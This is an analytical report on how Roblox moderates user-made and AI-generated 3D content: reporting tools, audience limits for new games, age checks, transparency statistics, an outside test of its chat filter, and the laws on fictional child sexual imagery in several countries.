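The player then uses Highlight Mode to choose what to report. In the first version, the player clicked on the picture and the software cast rays in a circle around the cursor. If the rays hit an avatar, the report included its details. Roblox says that in its internal research, children aged 9 to 13 could more easily highlight a problem and complete a report this way, but it doesn't say how many took part or how much they improved.

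Circles of rays worked for a few avatars but not for crowded scenery. In a garden where rocks overlap with swaying flowers and shrubs, a click near a flower could easily select the bush behind it. The first version also recorded identifiers only for avatars. If a player highlighted a wall with a slur on it, moderators received the picture but not the wall's identifier.

The current version of the reporting tool therefore copies part of the scene. Roblox's software keeps a complete description of each game's world, called the data model, but this can take up gigabytes, so the tool copies only the main objects needed to draw what the player sees. It uses a method that Roblox first developed for feedback on translations. The tool then places the player inside the copy to select the exact object in 3D. The report includes the object's data and an automatic screenshot.

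Roblox had announced the first stage of this in February 2026. Players would be able to tap an avatar (including its emotes), an object or a part of the on-screen menus. This gives moderators a link between a harmful scene and a particular thing in it, which RM3's shutdown chart doesn't give developers. Moderators may still not be able to find the culprit, because a wall's identifier, for example, shows which object the player meant but not necessarily who painted on it.

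### Evidence from the player's own device

Roblox chose to record the scene on the device of the player making the report rather than on the game server, because a server copy would miss anything that a script showed to only one player. Some physical effects, such as falling debris, may also differ between the device and the server.

The disadvantage is that the player controls the device, so someone with an altered copy of the program could fabricate a scene in which an innocent person's avatar wears something offensive. To prevent this, Roblox compares each report with other signals and discards inaccurate reports. It likens this to forecasting the weather when a few stations give bad readings.

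The company hasn't identified these signals, presumably to avoid helping people who fabricate evidence. Some false reports should be easy to catch, because the server records what each avatar is wearing and several other players may have seen the same avatar. But neither check works well for something that a script showed to only one player. In that case, a truthful report and a fabricated one could both conflict with the server's record, so Roblox may have to examine the script.

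### What the reports have achieved

Players' reports lead to the automatic removal of more than 19,000 avatars a month, based on data from March 2026. In about 19% of eligible reports, the player had highlighted something or drawn on the picture. Roblox also uses the reports as an early sign that a game may be inappropriate.

The 19,000 avatars also give some indication of what automatic checks miss. Roblox has scanned complete avatars after each change since January 2026, so many of the avatars that players reported in March had probably passed that scan. Calculating the scan's recall would also require Roblox to publish how many bad avatars the scan stopped and estimate how many got through unreported.

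The system removes a little over 600 avatars a day. Rezende (2026), in *Roblox Eleva a Segurança com IA 'Observadora' e Moderação Espacial em 3D*, an article for a Brazilian games site, incorrectly reported more than 19,000 a day, which would be almost 590,000 a month.

Roblox also redesigned the rest of its reporting process in 2026. *Major Updates to In-Game Reporting Tools* (2026) describes a form that uses simpler language, skips questions that don't apply and sends each report to the most suitable team. A child doesn't need to know which rule somebody broke. The form can also suggest blocking the other player or contacting a helpline while moderators review the report.

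Roblox said that it could notify players in about 99% of the cases where it acted on their reports, but it didn't publish the share of reports that led to action. Children often heard nothing when their reports didn't lead to action. Roblox planned to fix this between July and September with an inbox that shows the status of every report. A child who never gets an answer may reasonably stop reporting, and Roblox would then lose examples that it uses to train its automatic filters.

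Moving scenes remain a weak point. Roblox wrote in July 2026 that each report captures a single moment, and that it planned to add a sequence over time later in the year, but didn't give the sequence's length. This doesn't support Rezende's claim that each report records the last 20 seconds of play in 3D. Under the July system, a child who reports two avatars for a sexual dance can identify them and perhaps the emotes, but can't show moderators how the avatars moved.

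## Limiting who can see a new creation

RM3's shutdowns and players' reports both happen after somebody has seen the harmful scene. A platform can reduce the damage by controlling who sees new material first. If a filter can't tell whether an object or game is harmful, the platform can show it to a small or older audience, then let younger players in if no problem turns up.

In the earlier example with invented numbers, a filter wrongly flagged 198 harmless scenes and missed 20 harmful ones. If the platform let only the makers see flagged scenes, children could keep playing in the 198 harmless scenes they had made, but also in the 80 harmful ones that the filter correctly flagged. If it opened unflagged scenes only to older players at first, the 20 missed scenes wouldn't immediately reach other young children.

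Roblox doesn't reserve these limits for doubtful cases. It has applied them to new material by default, however harmless it looks.

### Objects that only their maker can see

The strictest limit is to show a new creation only to its maker. When Roblox updated Cube in July 2025, objects that players generated inside a game were visible only to the player who requested them, according to Roblox's *[Beta] Cube 3D Model Updates*. These objects disappeared at the end of the session and never entered the player's inventory. Objects that developers generated in Studio did go into their inventories, for use in any game.

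Showing a generated object only to the player who created it keeps that player from using it to shock or insult others. It also prevents harmful combinations of two players' objects, because nobody sees both. One player can still arrange several harmless objects into something harmful, but no other player can see it in the game.

In the same update, Roblox raised each game's limit from five to 30 generations a minute. Someone alone in a game could therefore test ten wordings against the filter in 20 seconds instead of two minutes. Repeated attempts matter less when nobody else can see the result, although someone who gets past the filter could still post a screenshot elsewhere.

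The drawback of keeping objects private is that a child who generates a treehouse can't show it to friends. Roblox told developers it was working on making the objects visible to other players. Once it does, everyone in the server can see any object the filter wrongly allows.

### Games that open to older players first

Build expands a new game's audience in stages. A ten-year-old can try a game out with up to ten friends, then publish it if it passes a quick safety check. If it fails, Roblox tells the child what to fix, and the child can try again. Once the game is published, people in nearly every country can play it if they have proved through an age check that they are 16 or over.

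Most of the child's classmates can't play the published game, but adult strangers can. Roblox's general publishing rules make an exception for Trusted Friends, a label for people the creator knows and trusts, so a few classmates may be able to play. Parents can approve or decline these friendships until their child turns 13.

Build also gives every game a Moderate content rating, so the child doesn't have to fill in a questionnaire. The rating doesn't show what a game contains, since a game about collecting coins gets the same one as a game about escaping a monster. Roblox doesn't allow Moderate games on accounts for children aged five to eight. A creator who wants players aged 9 to 15 has to put the game through a longer review.

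Roblox set these ages when Build was available only in New Zealand. Neither Сизов's September report on its expansion nor Mobilegamer.biz's account of the October shareholder letter mentions a change to the minimum age for makers or players, so the limits of 9 and 16 probably still apply. But Roblox did relax the review that lets games reach younger players.

### The catalogue for under-16s

In June 2026 Roblox introduced two restricted types of account worldwide, after a trial in four countries. Roblox (2026) places users in them automatically:

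| Account | Who gets it | Games they can play |
|---|---|---|
| Roblox Kids | Anyone checked as 5 to 8, or unchecked and claiming to be 5 to 8 | Reviewed games rated Minimal or Mild |
| Roblox Select | Anyone checked as 9 to 15, or unchecked and claiming to be 9 or older | Reviewed games rated Minimal, Mild or Moderate |
| Roblox | Anyone checked as 16 or older | All games except those rated Restricted, which are for adults |

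The two restricted accounts exclude games with social hangouts, free-form drawing or sensitive issues, whatever their rating. According to Roblox's *Weekly Recap* (2026), the minimum age for these games rose from 13 to 16 on 19 May. The exclusion removes some of the places where players can most easily combine harmless parts into something harmful, though perhaps not all, because Roblox's 2025 rules were more lenient about building with approved objects than about drawing.

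A game that avoids the excluded types still has to qualify. Its creator needs an account in good standing, two-factor authentication, and either a subscription at least two months old or a refundable deposit, which was 1,000 Robux (Roblox's currency) per game in June. The game then opens to players aged 16 and over while Roblox reviews the gameplay and any moderation reports. It becomes eligible for the younger accounts after enough "highly engaged" players try it within 60 days.

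To count as highly engaged, a player must have had an account for some time, spent time in the game and recently bought something on Roblox. The purchase requirement makes it expensive to fake an audience with bots. RM3 also checks whether the engagement is genuine. Roblox hasn't published the exact cut-offs, and one developer complained that the definition was a "black box".

The requirements in force in August, as Roblox described them then, were noticeably stricter than those at the start of December:

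| Requirement | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Plays by highly engaged players | 500 | 100 |
| Verification for a creator under 18 | Government ID or a linked parent's account | Face scan |
| Deposit for a faster review | 100,000 Robux | 50,000 Robux |

These changes apply to all games, and Roblox hasn't linked them to Build. But a ten-year-old with a Build game can now complete the verification step without a parent.

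The lower threshold also gives older players less time to find problems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one player in 50 comes across something harmful in a game, and one in ten of those players reports it. Each play then has a 0.2% chance of producing a report. The chance of at least one report is 63% over 500 plays (1 − 0.998^500), but only 18% over 100. The real chance should be higher, because players who don't count as highly engaged can also send reports, and Roblox reviews the gameplay too.

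Most games won't get even 100 plays. The 70,000 games published with Build by October would need seven million qualifying plays in total. In *Game Stuck at Ages 16+ Despite Meeting All Reach Requirements*, a thread on Roblox's developer forum, a developer asked how people making games for under-16s were supposed to attract the older players needed to qualify. Roblox now sells advertising aimed at those older players.

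A creator can also skip the threshold by paying the larger deposit. Under terms Roblox (2026) announced in June, staff or software (Roblox didn't specify which) would review the game within 48 hours, even if it was still private. A game that passed could go to children of all ages before any older players had tried it. Roblox intended this for studios with a fixed launch date and promised to apply the same content standards. But a review of a private game can't show what a crowd of players will do with it, so this route gives up most of the benefit of starting with older players where harmful combinations are concerned.

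A Build game can also easily change after it has qualified. Roblox (2026) calls its selection process "continuous", which suggests that it keeps checking games, but it hasn't explained whether a large change limits a game to older players again.

By the end of July, younger users could play about 30,000 games, nearly 50% more than at launch, according to Outlook Respawn's *Roblox Advances Safety Goals While Expanding AI Team* (2026). Parents can approve additional games individually for their own child, except those rated Restricted.

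### How accurate the age checks are

All of these limits depend on Roblox knowing how old its users are. Users usually record a video selfie, and software from the company Persona estimates their age from it. Roblox says the videos are deleted afterwards (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Users can also prove their age with an identity document. Since January 2026, Roblox has required an age check from anyone who wants to chat.

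In a response to Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, Roblox cited a test of Persona's age-estimation software by the Age Check Certification Scheme, a British testing organisation. For people under 18, the software's estimates were too high or too low by an average of 1.4 years (the mean absolute error).

An average error doesn't reveal how many children end up in the wrong group, but a rough calculation is possible. If the mistakes follow a bell curve centred on the true age, a mean absolute error of 1.4 years implies a standard deviation of about 1.75 years (1.4 / 0.798). With a cut-off at an estimated age of 16, these would be the chances of a child passing as 16 or older:

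| True age | Chance of passing as 16 or older |
|---|---|
| Exactly 15 | 28% |
| Exactly 14 | 13% |
| Exactly 13 | 4% |
| Exactly 12 | 1% |

The cut-off would therefore keep out nearly all 12-year-olds but a much smaller share of 15-year-olds. The same error would put 28% of users who have just turned 17 on the account for younger teenagers. It would also let 28% of children who have just turned eight pass as nine, the minimum age for using Build.

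The real rates could differ considerably. Roblox could require an estimate well above 16, which would keep out more 15-year-olds but also more 17-year-olds. The software may do worse with a poor camera in a dark bedroom than it did in the test. A single average for all under-18s can't show whether the software is less accurate for nine-year-olds than for older teenagers, or whether its accuracy varies by skin tone.

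Parents can use the parental controls to correct their child's age once. Adults can also reset a wrong result once, or use an identity document. A parent's correction helps a 12-year-old whose age the software estimated as 16, but only if the parent notices the error, since the child has little reason to mention it.

An accurate age check can still fail if somebody else uses the account. Roblox acknowledges that users may borrow accounts or share devices with siblings and adults, and it looks for behaviour that doesn't match the checked age, such as someone playing like a teenager or an adult on a young child's account. This could reveal an adult trying to reach children. The reverse case matters more for new games, because a nine-year-old using a 17-year-old sister's account can play every unreviewed Build game. Roblox hasn't disclosed how often it detects either case.

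### How many users have had a check

PPC Land reported that 45% of Roblox's daily users had completed an age check by the end of January 2026. Mobilegamer.biz reported that the share was 57% in the second quarter and 64% by the end of the third, with more than 80% among users aged 13 to 17. The overall share had reached 80% in Australia and 75% in the United States and the United Kingdom. Roblox's long-term goal is 90%.

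Roblox has checked the ages of 64% of its 138 million daily users, which leaves about 50 million unchecked. This matters less for new games, because anyone without a check gets one of the restricted accounts. An unchecked ten-year-old who claims to be 30 can still play only the games for 9-to-15-year-olds and can't chat. But a six-year-old who claims to be nine and never completes a check can play games rated Moderate that Roblox would otherwise withhold.

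### The first people to see it

Even when the age checks work well, they don't protect the child who makes the content. If Build produces something frightening from a harmless request, a nine-year-old may be the first person to see it. Roblox plainly expects this to happen sometimes, because Build has a button for users to report inappropriate results from their own sessions. Only a check that finishes before the result appears can keep the child from seeing it.

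The maker's friends may be the next to see a new creation. Roblox describes Build's safety check as part of publishing, but children can share the private link before they publish. Unless Roblox also checks the game earlier, ten nine-year-olds can play it before Roblox has approved it for a 16-year-old.

The first public audience also includes minors. Players aged 16 and 17 can enter a new game as soon as it passes the quick check, and their plays and reports help Roblox decide whether it is suitable for younger children. Roblox could open new games only to adults at first, as it already has a separate category of games for them. New games would then take longer to find enough players, and more would probably never reach children.

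Older players are also imperfect testers. A 17-year-old may not think to report a scene that would give a nine-year-old nightmares. And if the harm depends on what players do together, 100 plays by older teenagers and adults may not reveal how nine-year-olds will behave when the game opens to them.

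## What platform records and outside tests show

Filters, server shutdowns and age limits each stop some harmful material, but a child's exposure depends on how much gets past all of them. Platforms publish large numbers about their moderation, partly because EU law requires it and a California law used to. Most of these numbers cover only what the company caught, and few are about user-built worlds.

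### What Roblox counted in California

Roblox's *Q3 2023 California AB 587 Transparency Report* includes a rare count of 3D material. From July to September 2023, before Roblox released Cube or Build, users uploaded about 282 billion items. Roblox flagged 15.2 million of them, or 0.0054%, for harassment, hate speech or extremism. The flagged total doesn't include sexual content.

| Type of content | Items flagged | Items that led to a penalty for a user |
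|---|---|---|
| Text chat | 13,565,015 | 13,563,640 |
| Voice chat | 1,154,919 | 1,154,886 |
| Images | 358,023 | 172,003 |
| Places | 5,517 | 4,881 |
| Models | 673 | 669 |
| Meshes | 158 | 0 |
| 3D accessories | 29 | 0 |

Text chat makes up 89% of the flagged items and probably an even larger share of the 282 billion total, so the headline rate of 0.0054% mostly reflects chat. A place is a single 3D world within a game, and people played more than 5 million games that quarter. The 5,517 flagged places equal about 0.11% of that number, which is 20 times the headline rate. This comparison is rough because a game can contain several places.

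The count of 158 meshes could be low because hateful shapes were rare or because Roblox's filters missed most of them. Some harmful content may also be counted in other rows. For example, Roblox would probably have counted a swastika on a flat panel as an image. The table has no row for combinations, such as an outfit or an arrangement of blocks.

The headline rate can also rise while the number of violations falls. Roblox's *Q4 2023 California AB 587 Transparency Report* shows that the company flagged 12.8 million items, 16% fewer than in the previous quarter, but the rate rose to 0.0063% because the total shrank to about 204 billion items. Roblox cited this rate in *Driving Civility and Safety for All Users* and concluded that safety issues are "not widespread or systemic". A low rate across 204 billion chat messages and other items can't support that conclusion for games.

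According to the first report, users' abuse reports led to 44% of the flags, so in those cases somebody had usually encountered the content before Roblox acted. The report attributes only 3% to "machine detection", but software may have found far more, because the largest category, "moderator review", can involve both people and machines.

### What the European reports add

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish moderation data every year. Roblox's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) lists 2,563,531 actions the company took in the EU on its own initiative. It sorts them by legal category and doesn't separate 3D objects, avatars or games.

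The categories fit a children's game platform badly. About 45% of the actions are in "other violation of terms and conditions", which may include most of the sexual content, since there is no separate category for it. "Protection of minors" has 3,417 actions and "self harm" has 34. Roblox has about 46.6 million monthly users in the EU, so 34 self-harm actions in a year more likely reflect how the company sorts violations than how often users break the self-harm rule.

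The total also leaves out the actions Roblox took in response to users' reports, and there appear to have been many. Roblox suspended or terminated 599,248 accounts on its own initiative, but received 2,755,763 appeals against suspensions and terminations. Even if all of those account holders had appealed, more than two million appeals would remain. Most of these probably followed penalties based on reports, though some users may have appealed more than once.

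Appeals reveal some of the content that was wrongly removed. Roblox fully reversed 25% of the 374,241 removals that users appealed, and partly reversed another 7%. Across all types of penalty, it fully or partly reversed 13%. According to the European Commission, the EU's executive body, platforms overall have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions appealed since the law took effect.

A reversal rate measures the share of appealed removals that were overturned, which differs from both the false-positive rate and the share of all removals that were wrong. People who think they were treated unfairly are more likely to appeal, while a nine-year-old whose castle is removed may not know how. A high rate could mean that the filters make many mistakes or that the people who handle appeals are lenient.

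According to the report, Roblox checks 3D assets partly by photographing them from several angles and having software examine the pictures. Roblox's *2024 Digital Services Act Transparency Report* described the same method a year earlier. Neither report gives the number of angles.

The EU also keeps a public database of individual moderation decisions, but it has no content type for a 3D object, avatar or game. The European Commission's *API and Schema* lists the types a platform can choose, which include text, image, video and app. In one decision from July 2026, Roblox's software, without human involvement, permanently banned a user for terrorism or violent extremism. The European Commission's *Statement of reason details* (2026) gives the content type only as "Other" and "Roblox developer tool", so the item could have been a flag, a script or a playable re-enactment of an attack.

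Better data may be coming. The European Commission designated Roblox a very large online platform on 31 August 2026, and the company must meet the extra obligations by January 2027, according to *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026), by the law firm Slaughter and May. Roblox will have to commission independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. It will also have to publish moderation figures twice a year, as the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) describes. More frequent reports with the same categories wouldn't help much, but a researcher with access to the data could count scenes.

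In August, US Senators Hawley and Durbin (2026) asked Roblox for internal documents and its yearly spending on safety since 2018. The spending figures would indicate how much effort the company puts into safety but wouldn't measure how well its filters work.

### Why removals don't measure harm

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform removes 900 harmful games in March and another 900 in April. If users published 1,000 harmful games in March and 3,000 in April, the platform's recall fell from 90% to 30%. The platform can't calculate recall without estimating how many harmful games it missed.

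Even recall doesn't show how much harmful content children saw. If the 100 games missed in March had ten plays each, children entered a harmful game 1,000 times. If one of those games had 200,000 plays, recall would still be 90%. RM3's daily count of shutdowns doesn't show this either, because nobody outside Roblox knows how many servers it should have closed or who was in them.

Prevalence, the estimated share of all views that contain a violation, comes closer to measuring exposure. A platform can estimate it by having people check a random sample of views for violations. Popular items appear in the sample more often than obscure ones, and the sample includes harmful items that every filter missed.

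Snap, the company behind the messaging app Snapchat, publishes prevalence next to its enforcement figures. Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the second half of 2025, when the company took about 10.5 million enforcement actions and about 0.01% of views contained a violation. The two measures can point in opposite directions:

| Policy | Enforcement actions | Share of views with a violation |
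|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 1,146,275 | 0.00050% |
| Weapons | 324,887 | 0.00251% |

Snap acted against drug content three and a half times as often as against weapons content, but a view was five times as likely to contain a weapons violation as a drug violation. Enforcement counts alone would therefore give the wrong idea of which one users saw more often. The two measures don't cover exactly the same material, because Snap calculates prevalence only for photo and video posts, while enforcement also covers accounts.

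Meta reports the prevalence of violations by type. According to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), the share of Facebook views that contained adult nudity or sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta also estimates that the precision of its enforcement is about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

Reported prevalence depends on how a company measures it. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), reported nudity on Instagram rose because Meta had improved its measurement, not because people were seeing more of it. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta announced that it had begun using AI to help measure prevalence. If that AI misses the same violations as the AI that removes content, the estimate will be too low.

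Roblox's first California report includes a figure that resembles prevalence. Users viewed flagged content about 13.5 million times, which is equal to 0.0048% of the 282 billion total items. The figure includes only views of content that Roblox caught, so harmful items it missed count as harmless, and the figure could fall if the filters got worse. It also divides views by items, so a game with a million visits adds only one to the total.

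The report lists 87,157 views of flagged places, an average of about 16 per place. This suggests that most of the places were obscure or that Roblox found them quickly, although a single place could account for tens of thousands of the views. The report doesn't include the viewers' ages or any view counts for flagged meshes and models.

### Measuring prevalence in a 3D world

A platform could measure players' exposure to harmful content by sampling random moments of play and finding the share in which something harmful was on the player's screen. A photo is either seen or not, but a player may spend an hour in a game and pass an offensive drawing in ten seconds, so counting the whole visit as harmful would exaggerate the exposure. Roblox could probably use RM3's snapshots for the sampling. It could also calculate the figure separately for each age group.

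The sample would have to be large. If 0.01% of moments are harmful, a sample of 10,000 snapshots contains one harmful moment on average, and often none. For an estimate to be within 20% of the true value 95% of the time, the sample needs about (1.96 / 0.2)², or 96, harmful moments. That requires about 960,000 snapshots. At ten seconds each, people could judge them in about 2,700 hours, which is less than two weeks' work for 40 people. Roblox has thousands of moderators.

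An average can hide children who see far more violations than others, so the share of players exposed to at least one is a useful second measure.

### Fortnite and Horizon Worlds

Epic Games publishes an exposure rate for *Fortnite*, but only for voice chat. According to its *DSA Transparency Report* for February 2024 to February 2025, fewer than 0.25% of players on a given day are exposed to voice chat that breaks the rules. If the chance were exactly 0.25% and each day were independent, about 7% of people who played every day would be exposed within 30 days (1 − 0.9975^30). The real share could be much lower if the same players are exposed repeatedly.

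Epic says that software and human moderators review every user-made *Fortnite* island before players can enter, about 5,000 a day, and that it doesn't publish the ones that break its rules. *Fortnite* had more than 190,000 islands in April 2025.

Epic reviews every island before release, which gives it an advantage over a platform where a game goes live after a quick automatic check, but that doesn't prove *Fortnite*'s islands are safer than Roblox's games. As with private Roblox games, reviewers can't see before release what a crowd of players will do. And 5,000 reviews a day may leave little time for each island, depending on the number of moderators. To compare the two platforms, someone would have to sample published islands and games in the same way and judge them by the same rules.

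Meta's enforcement report gives prevalence for Facebook and Instagram but doesn't cover Horizon Worlds.

### An outside test of Roblox's chat filter

Roblox says it screened out almost all the violations uploaded between February and December 2024 before users saw them. It also says it detected violations in "as little as 0.01%" of about a trillion items. A test of chat can serve as a check on these claims, although chat is a different medium.

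In *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues (2026) recorded 336 hours of chat as players could see it. They made the recordings during 2024 and 2025 on public servers of four popular games, including *Brookhaven RP* and *Adopt Me!*, with the age setting at nine and up or 13 and up. Software turned the recordings into 2,040,839 text messages from 105,214 users, all of which had already been through Roblox's filter.

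The filter had replaced at least part of 88,273 messages, or 4.3%, with hash signs. That rate is more than 400 times the 0.01% that Roblox reported for all content. The figures don't necessarily conflict, since all four games attract a lot of conversation, the filter may hide many harmless words, and Roblox may not count a masked message as a violation. But the 0.01% figure doesn't show how often the filter masks what children write in chat.

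To find what the filter had missed, Kaushik and colleagues split the messages into 50-line conversations and had an AI model, gpt-oss-120b, flag the unsafe ones. In a test on 2,000 human-labelled conversations, the model caught 71% of the unsafe ones, but only 31% of the conversations it flagged were unsafe. The researchers therefore read 440 of the conversations it flagged in the full collection and confirmed that 322 were unsafe. These included bullying, sexual role-play, threats and talk of self-harm.

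This shows that harmful messages got through, but not how many. The researchers chose conversations from each category until they stopped finding new kinds of violation, so 322 out of 440 isn't a failure rate. Calculating the filter's recall would also require knowing how many masked messages were harmful. The recordings predate the age check for chat, so the mix of people talking may have changed.

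How users evaded the filter is more relevant to 3D worlds. The researchers read 12,612 messages from 94 users whose messages Roblox had previously masked. Some of these users split a word or request over several messages, replaced letters with numbers, or tried different spellings until one got through. Splitting a message is a text form of compositional harm. If Roblox's filter has trouble connecting five consecutive lines of chat, connecting a sign, a house and an avatar's gesture is unlikely to be easier.

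Roblox has published few figures that show how accurate its filters are. It reports that the latest version of its voice filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless speech and has a recall (the share of violations it catches) 92% higher than the first version's. Because that increase is relative, the latest version would catch 38% of violations if the first caught 20%, and 96% if the first caught 50%.

### What test accounts can show

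Researchers can also sign up as a child and check which games they can enter. ClickSafe Intelligence's *Beyond the Virtual Playground* (2025), a follow-up to a 2023 study, set out to do this on Roblox. Its aims included assessing the protections on accounts registered to minors, trying to bypass them, and looking for inappropriate content in games meant for young players.

One visit can prove that a child's account can reach a harmful game, but not how often children reach one, especially if the tester went looking for it. Even if testers picked 100 plays at random from those of real nine-year-olds and found nothing harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, a sample of 100 would contain no harmful plays about 5% of the time (0.97^100). Tests from 2025 predate Roblox's restricted accounts, so testers would need to repeat them to find out whether those accounts work.

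### AI-made and hand-made content

None of these platform reports separates AI-generated worlds or objects from those people made by hand. The reports therefore cannot show whether a game made with Build is more likely to break the rules than one made in Studio, or whether harmful objects from Cube get through more often than uploaded ones.

The EU's database has a content type called "synthetic media", and a platform can choose several types for one decision, so Roblox could label a harmful Build game as both "synthetic media" and "other". But the label would only let people count the AI-made items that Roblox caught. A fair comparison also needs the number of AI-made games, how often people played them, and how many harmful ones the filters missed.

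Roblox has at least part of this information for Build, because the tool makes the games on Roblox's own system. When the company told shareholders how many Build games people had published, it could have added how many of them it later removed and how often those had been played. Games made in Studio are harder to classify, since a developer may generate a tree with Cube, reshape it by hand and place it in a scene that an outside assistant laid out. Roblox would first need a rule for how much AI use makes such a game count as AI-made.

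## When a generated object or scene is illegal

Criminal law, like the platforms' reports, mostly doesn't distinguish AI-made material from hand-made material. Much of what a children's filter blocks, such as gore and crude sculptures, is legal for adults in many countries. Sexual depictions of children are the main exception, and can be illegal even when the child is invented and no photograph is involved.

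### United States

The main federal law on sexual depictions of fictional children is section 1466A of the criminal code, *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*. It applies to anyone who knowingly produces, distributes, receives or possesses an obscene depiction of a minor in sexually explicit conduct. The depiction can be "of any kind, including a drawing, cartoon, sculpture, or painting", and the minor doesn't have to exist. Stored data counts as a depiction if it is "capable of conversion into a visual image".

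To decide whether a work is obscene, a jury considers whether, taken as a whole, it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, is patently offensive, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Like scene-level moderation, this test applies to the assembled work rather than its parts. For depictions of certain acts, section 1466A requires only that the work lack serious value.

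A separate law covers sexually explicit photographs of real children, and computer images that an ordinary person couldn't tell apart from such photographs. Prosecutors don't have to prove that either kind is obscene. The lookalike category excludes drawings, cartoons and sculptures, so a cartoonish avatar can normally fall only under section 1466A.

In August 2026, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin limited section 1466A in *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). Prosecutors accuse Anderegg of using Stable Diffusion on his own laptop to make realistic images of invented children. The court upheld the dismissal of one charge, for possessing the images at home, but he still faces charges of producing them, distributing them and transferring them to a child under 16.

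The court relied on three Supreme Court decisions. In 1969 the Supreme Court held that people may possess obscene material in their own homes. In 1990 it made an exception for images of real children, because producing and circulating them harms those children. In 2002 it refused to extend that reasoning to images made without any child. Anderegg's images were obscene, but prosecutors conceded that they showed no real child, so the 1969 rule applied.

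| Material | Making and sharing it | Possessing it at home |
|---|---|---|
| Shows a real child | Crime | Crime |
| Invented child, obscene | Crime | Protected, under the Anderegg ruling |
| Invented child, not obscene | Protected, under the 2002 ruling | Protected, under the 2002 ruling |

The last row casts doubt on whether prosecutors can use the law on lookalike images when no real child is involved, and on the part of section 1466A that doesn't require obscenity. The 2002 ruling left open the status of innocent pictures of real children that someone has altered to look sexual.

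The government argued that offenders could use AI images to groom children, that the images could normalise abuse, that a ban would shrink the market for real abuse images, and that realistic fakes make real ones harder to prosecute. The appeals court said the Supreme Court had already rejected all four arguments. Two of the three judges added that they would welcome new guidance, given how much the technology has improved.

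In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, a different appeals court rejected a challenge to a conviction for receiving obscene anime images. It held that the Constitution doesn't protect obscene images, whether the children in them are real or fictional. In March 2026, Seaton's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, which they described as being about a hand-drawn cartoon with no real or real-looking person in it (Hall and Carpenter, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2026).

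The difference between possessing and receiving matters for online tools. Anderegg allegedly made his images on his own computer, but someone who uses Cube or Build gets the result from Roblox's servers, which looks more like receiving it. Neither ruling settles whether it counts as receiving. The protection for homes is unlikely to help platforms, because they store objects in data centres and send them to other people. However, the offence requires knowledge, so a company doesn't automatically commit a crime when its filter misses something.

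### United Kingdom

In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, possessing a "prohibited image" of a child is an offence under Section 62 of the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009*. The image must meet three conditions:

- It is pornographic, meaning that one must reasonably assume somebody produced it solely or mainly for sexual arousal.
- It shows one of the sexual subjects listed in the Act.
- It is grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene.

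If the image belongs to a series, the court also considers its context, so an image that would be pornographic on its own may not be when it is part of a story.

Section 65 of the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* defines an image to include moving or still images "produced by any means" and stored data that can be converted into an image. An imaginary child counts as a child, and so does a figure with some adult features if the predominant impression is of a child.

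The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers photographs of children and pseudo-photographs, which are images that appear to be photographs. These only have to be indecent to be illegal, a lower threshold than for non-photographic images. A photorealistic picture of a 3D model could count as a pseudo-photograph, but a picture of a blocky avatar almost certainly wouldn't.

Parliament has also created an offence aimed at tools. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will ban making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "thing" made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service. The maximum sentence is five years. The section had not come into force by late August 2026.

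According to the Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the offence targets people who optimise AI models to produce abuse images, and won't criminalise AI developers just because offenders misuse their models. Someone who retrained the open version of Cube for this purpose could therefore commit the offence, but Roblox wouldn't commit it merely by releasing a general tool. The Scottish version, in Part 5 of the Act, covers only tools for photographs and pseudo-photographs, so it wouldn't cover a tool that makes only cartoonish images.

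Since 29 June 2026, Part 5 has also made it an offence to make or supply a generator of fake intimate images of people. A developer has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent people from making such images without consent. Whether a developer is guilty could therefore depend on the quality of its filter.

### European Union and Australia

The EU's minimum standard is narrower. Its 2011 directive on child sexual abuse requires member states to ban "realistic images" of children in sexually explicit conduct, including invented children. It doesn't require them to ban plainly unrealistic ones, though they can. States may exempt people who make realistic images without using real abuse material and keep them solely for private use, if there is no risk of the images spreading.

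In February 2024 the European Commission proposed a new version that would add realistic "reproductions or representations", wording that fits a 3D model better. By June 2025 the Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament had each adopted a position, but they still had to negotiate a final text.

Australia's federal Criminal Code is much broader. It defines "material" to include any form, or combination of forms, that can constitute a communication. It covers a "representation of a person" who appears to be under 18 and is shown in a sexual pose or activity, if reasonable people would find the depiction offensive in all the circumstances. It also covers offensive depictions of children as victims of torture, cruelty or physical abuse, so some non-sexual scenes could be illegal.

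An Australian court has applied this law to unrealistic figures. In 2008 the Supreme Court of New South Wales upheld a man's conviction over sexual cartoons of the children from *The Simpsons*, ruling that a cartoon character could be a "person" under the law.

### A mesh that nobody has rendered

None of these rulings involved a mesh, an avatar or a live scene, so applying the laws to 3D worlds means relying mainly on the statutory text.

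A generated mesh of an illegal figure seems to fit both the American and British wording on data that can be converted into an image, even if nobody ever opens the file. The file contains only coordinates and triangles, but ordinary 3D software can turn it into a picture almost instantly. In the United States, a prosecutor might also call the mesh a digital sculpture.

A defence lawyer could reply that the picture depends on a camera position and lighting that aren't in the file. This argument is weak if a figure is recognisable from most directions, but stronger if a heap of shapes forms an illegal image from only one angle, especially one the owner never found.

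The law cannot treat all data that a computer can use to make a picture as an illegal image, or every image generator would be illegal. The Home Office factsheet describes models optimised to produce abuse images as "not currently illegal", which is why Parliament created the new offence. A finished mesh is much closer to a picture than a generator is. A procedural model that forms an illegal figure at only one of its settings falls between the two, and neither country's definition clearly covers it.

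### A scene with blocky avatars

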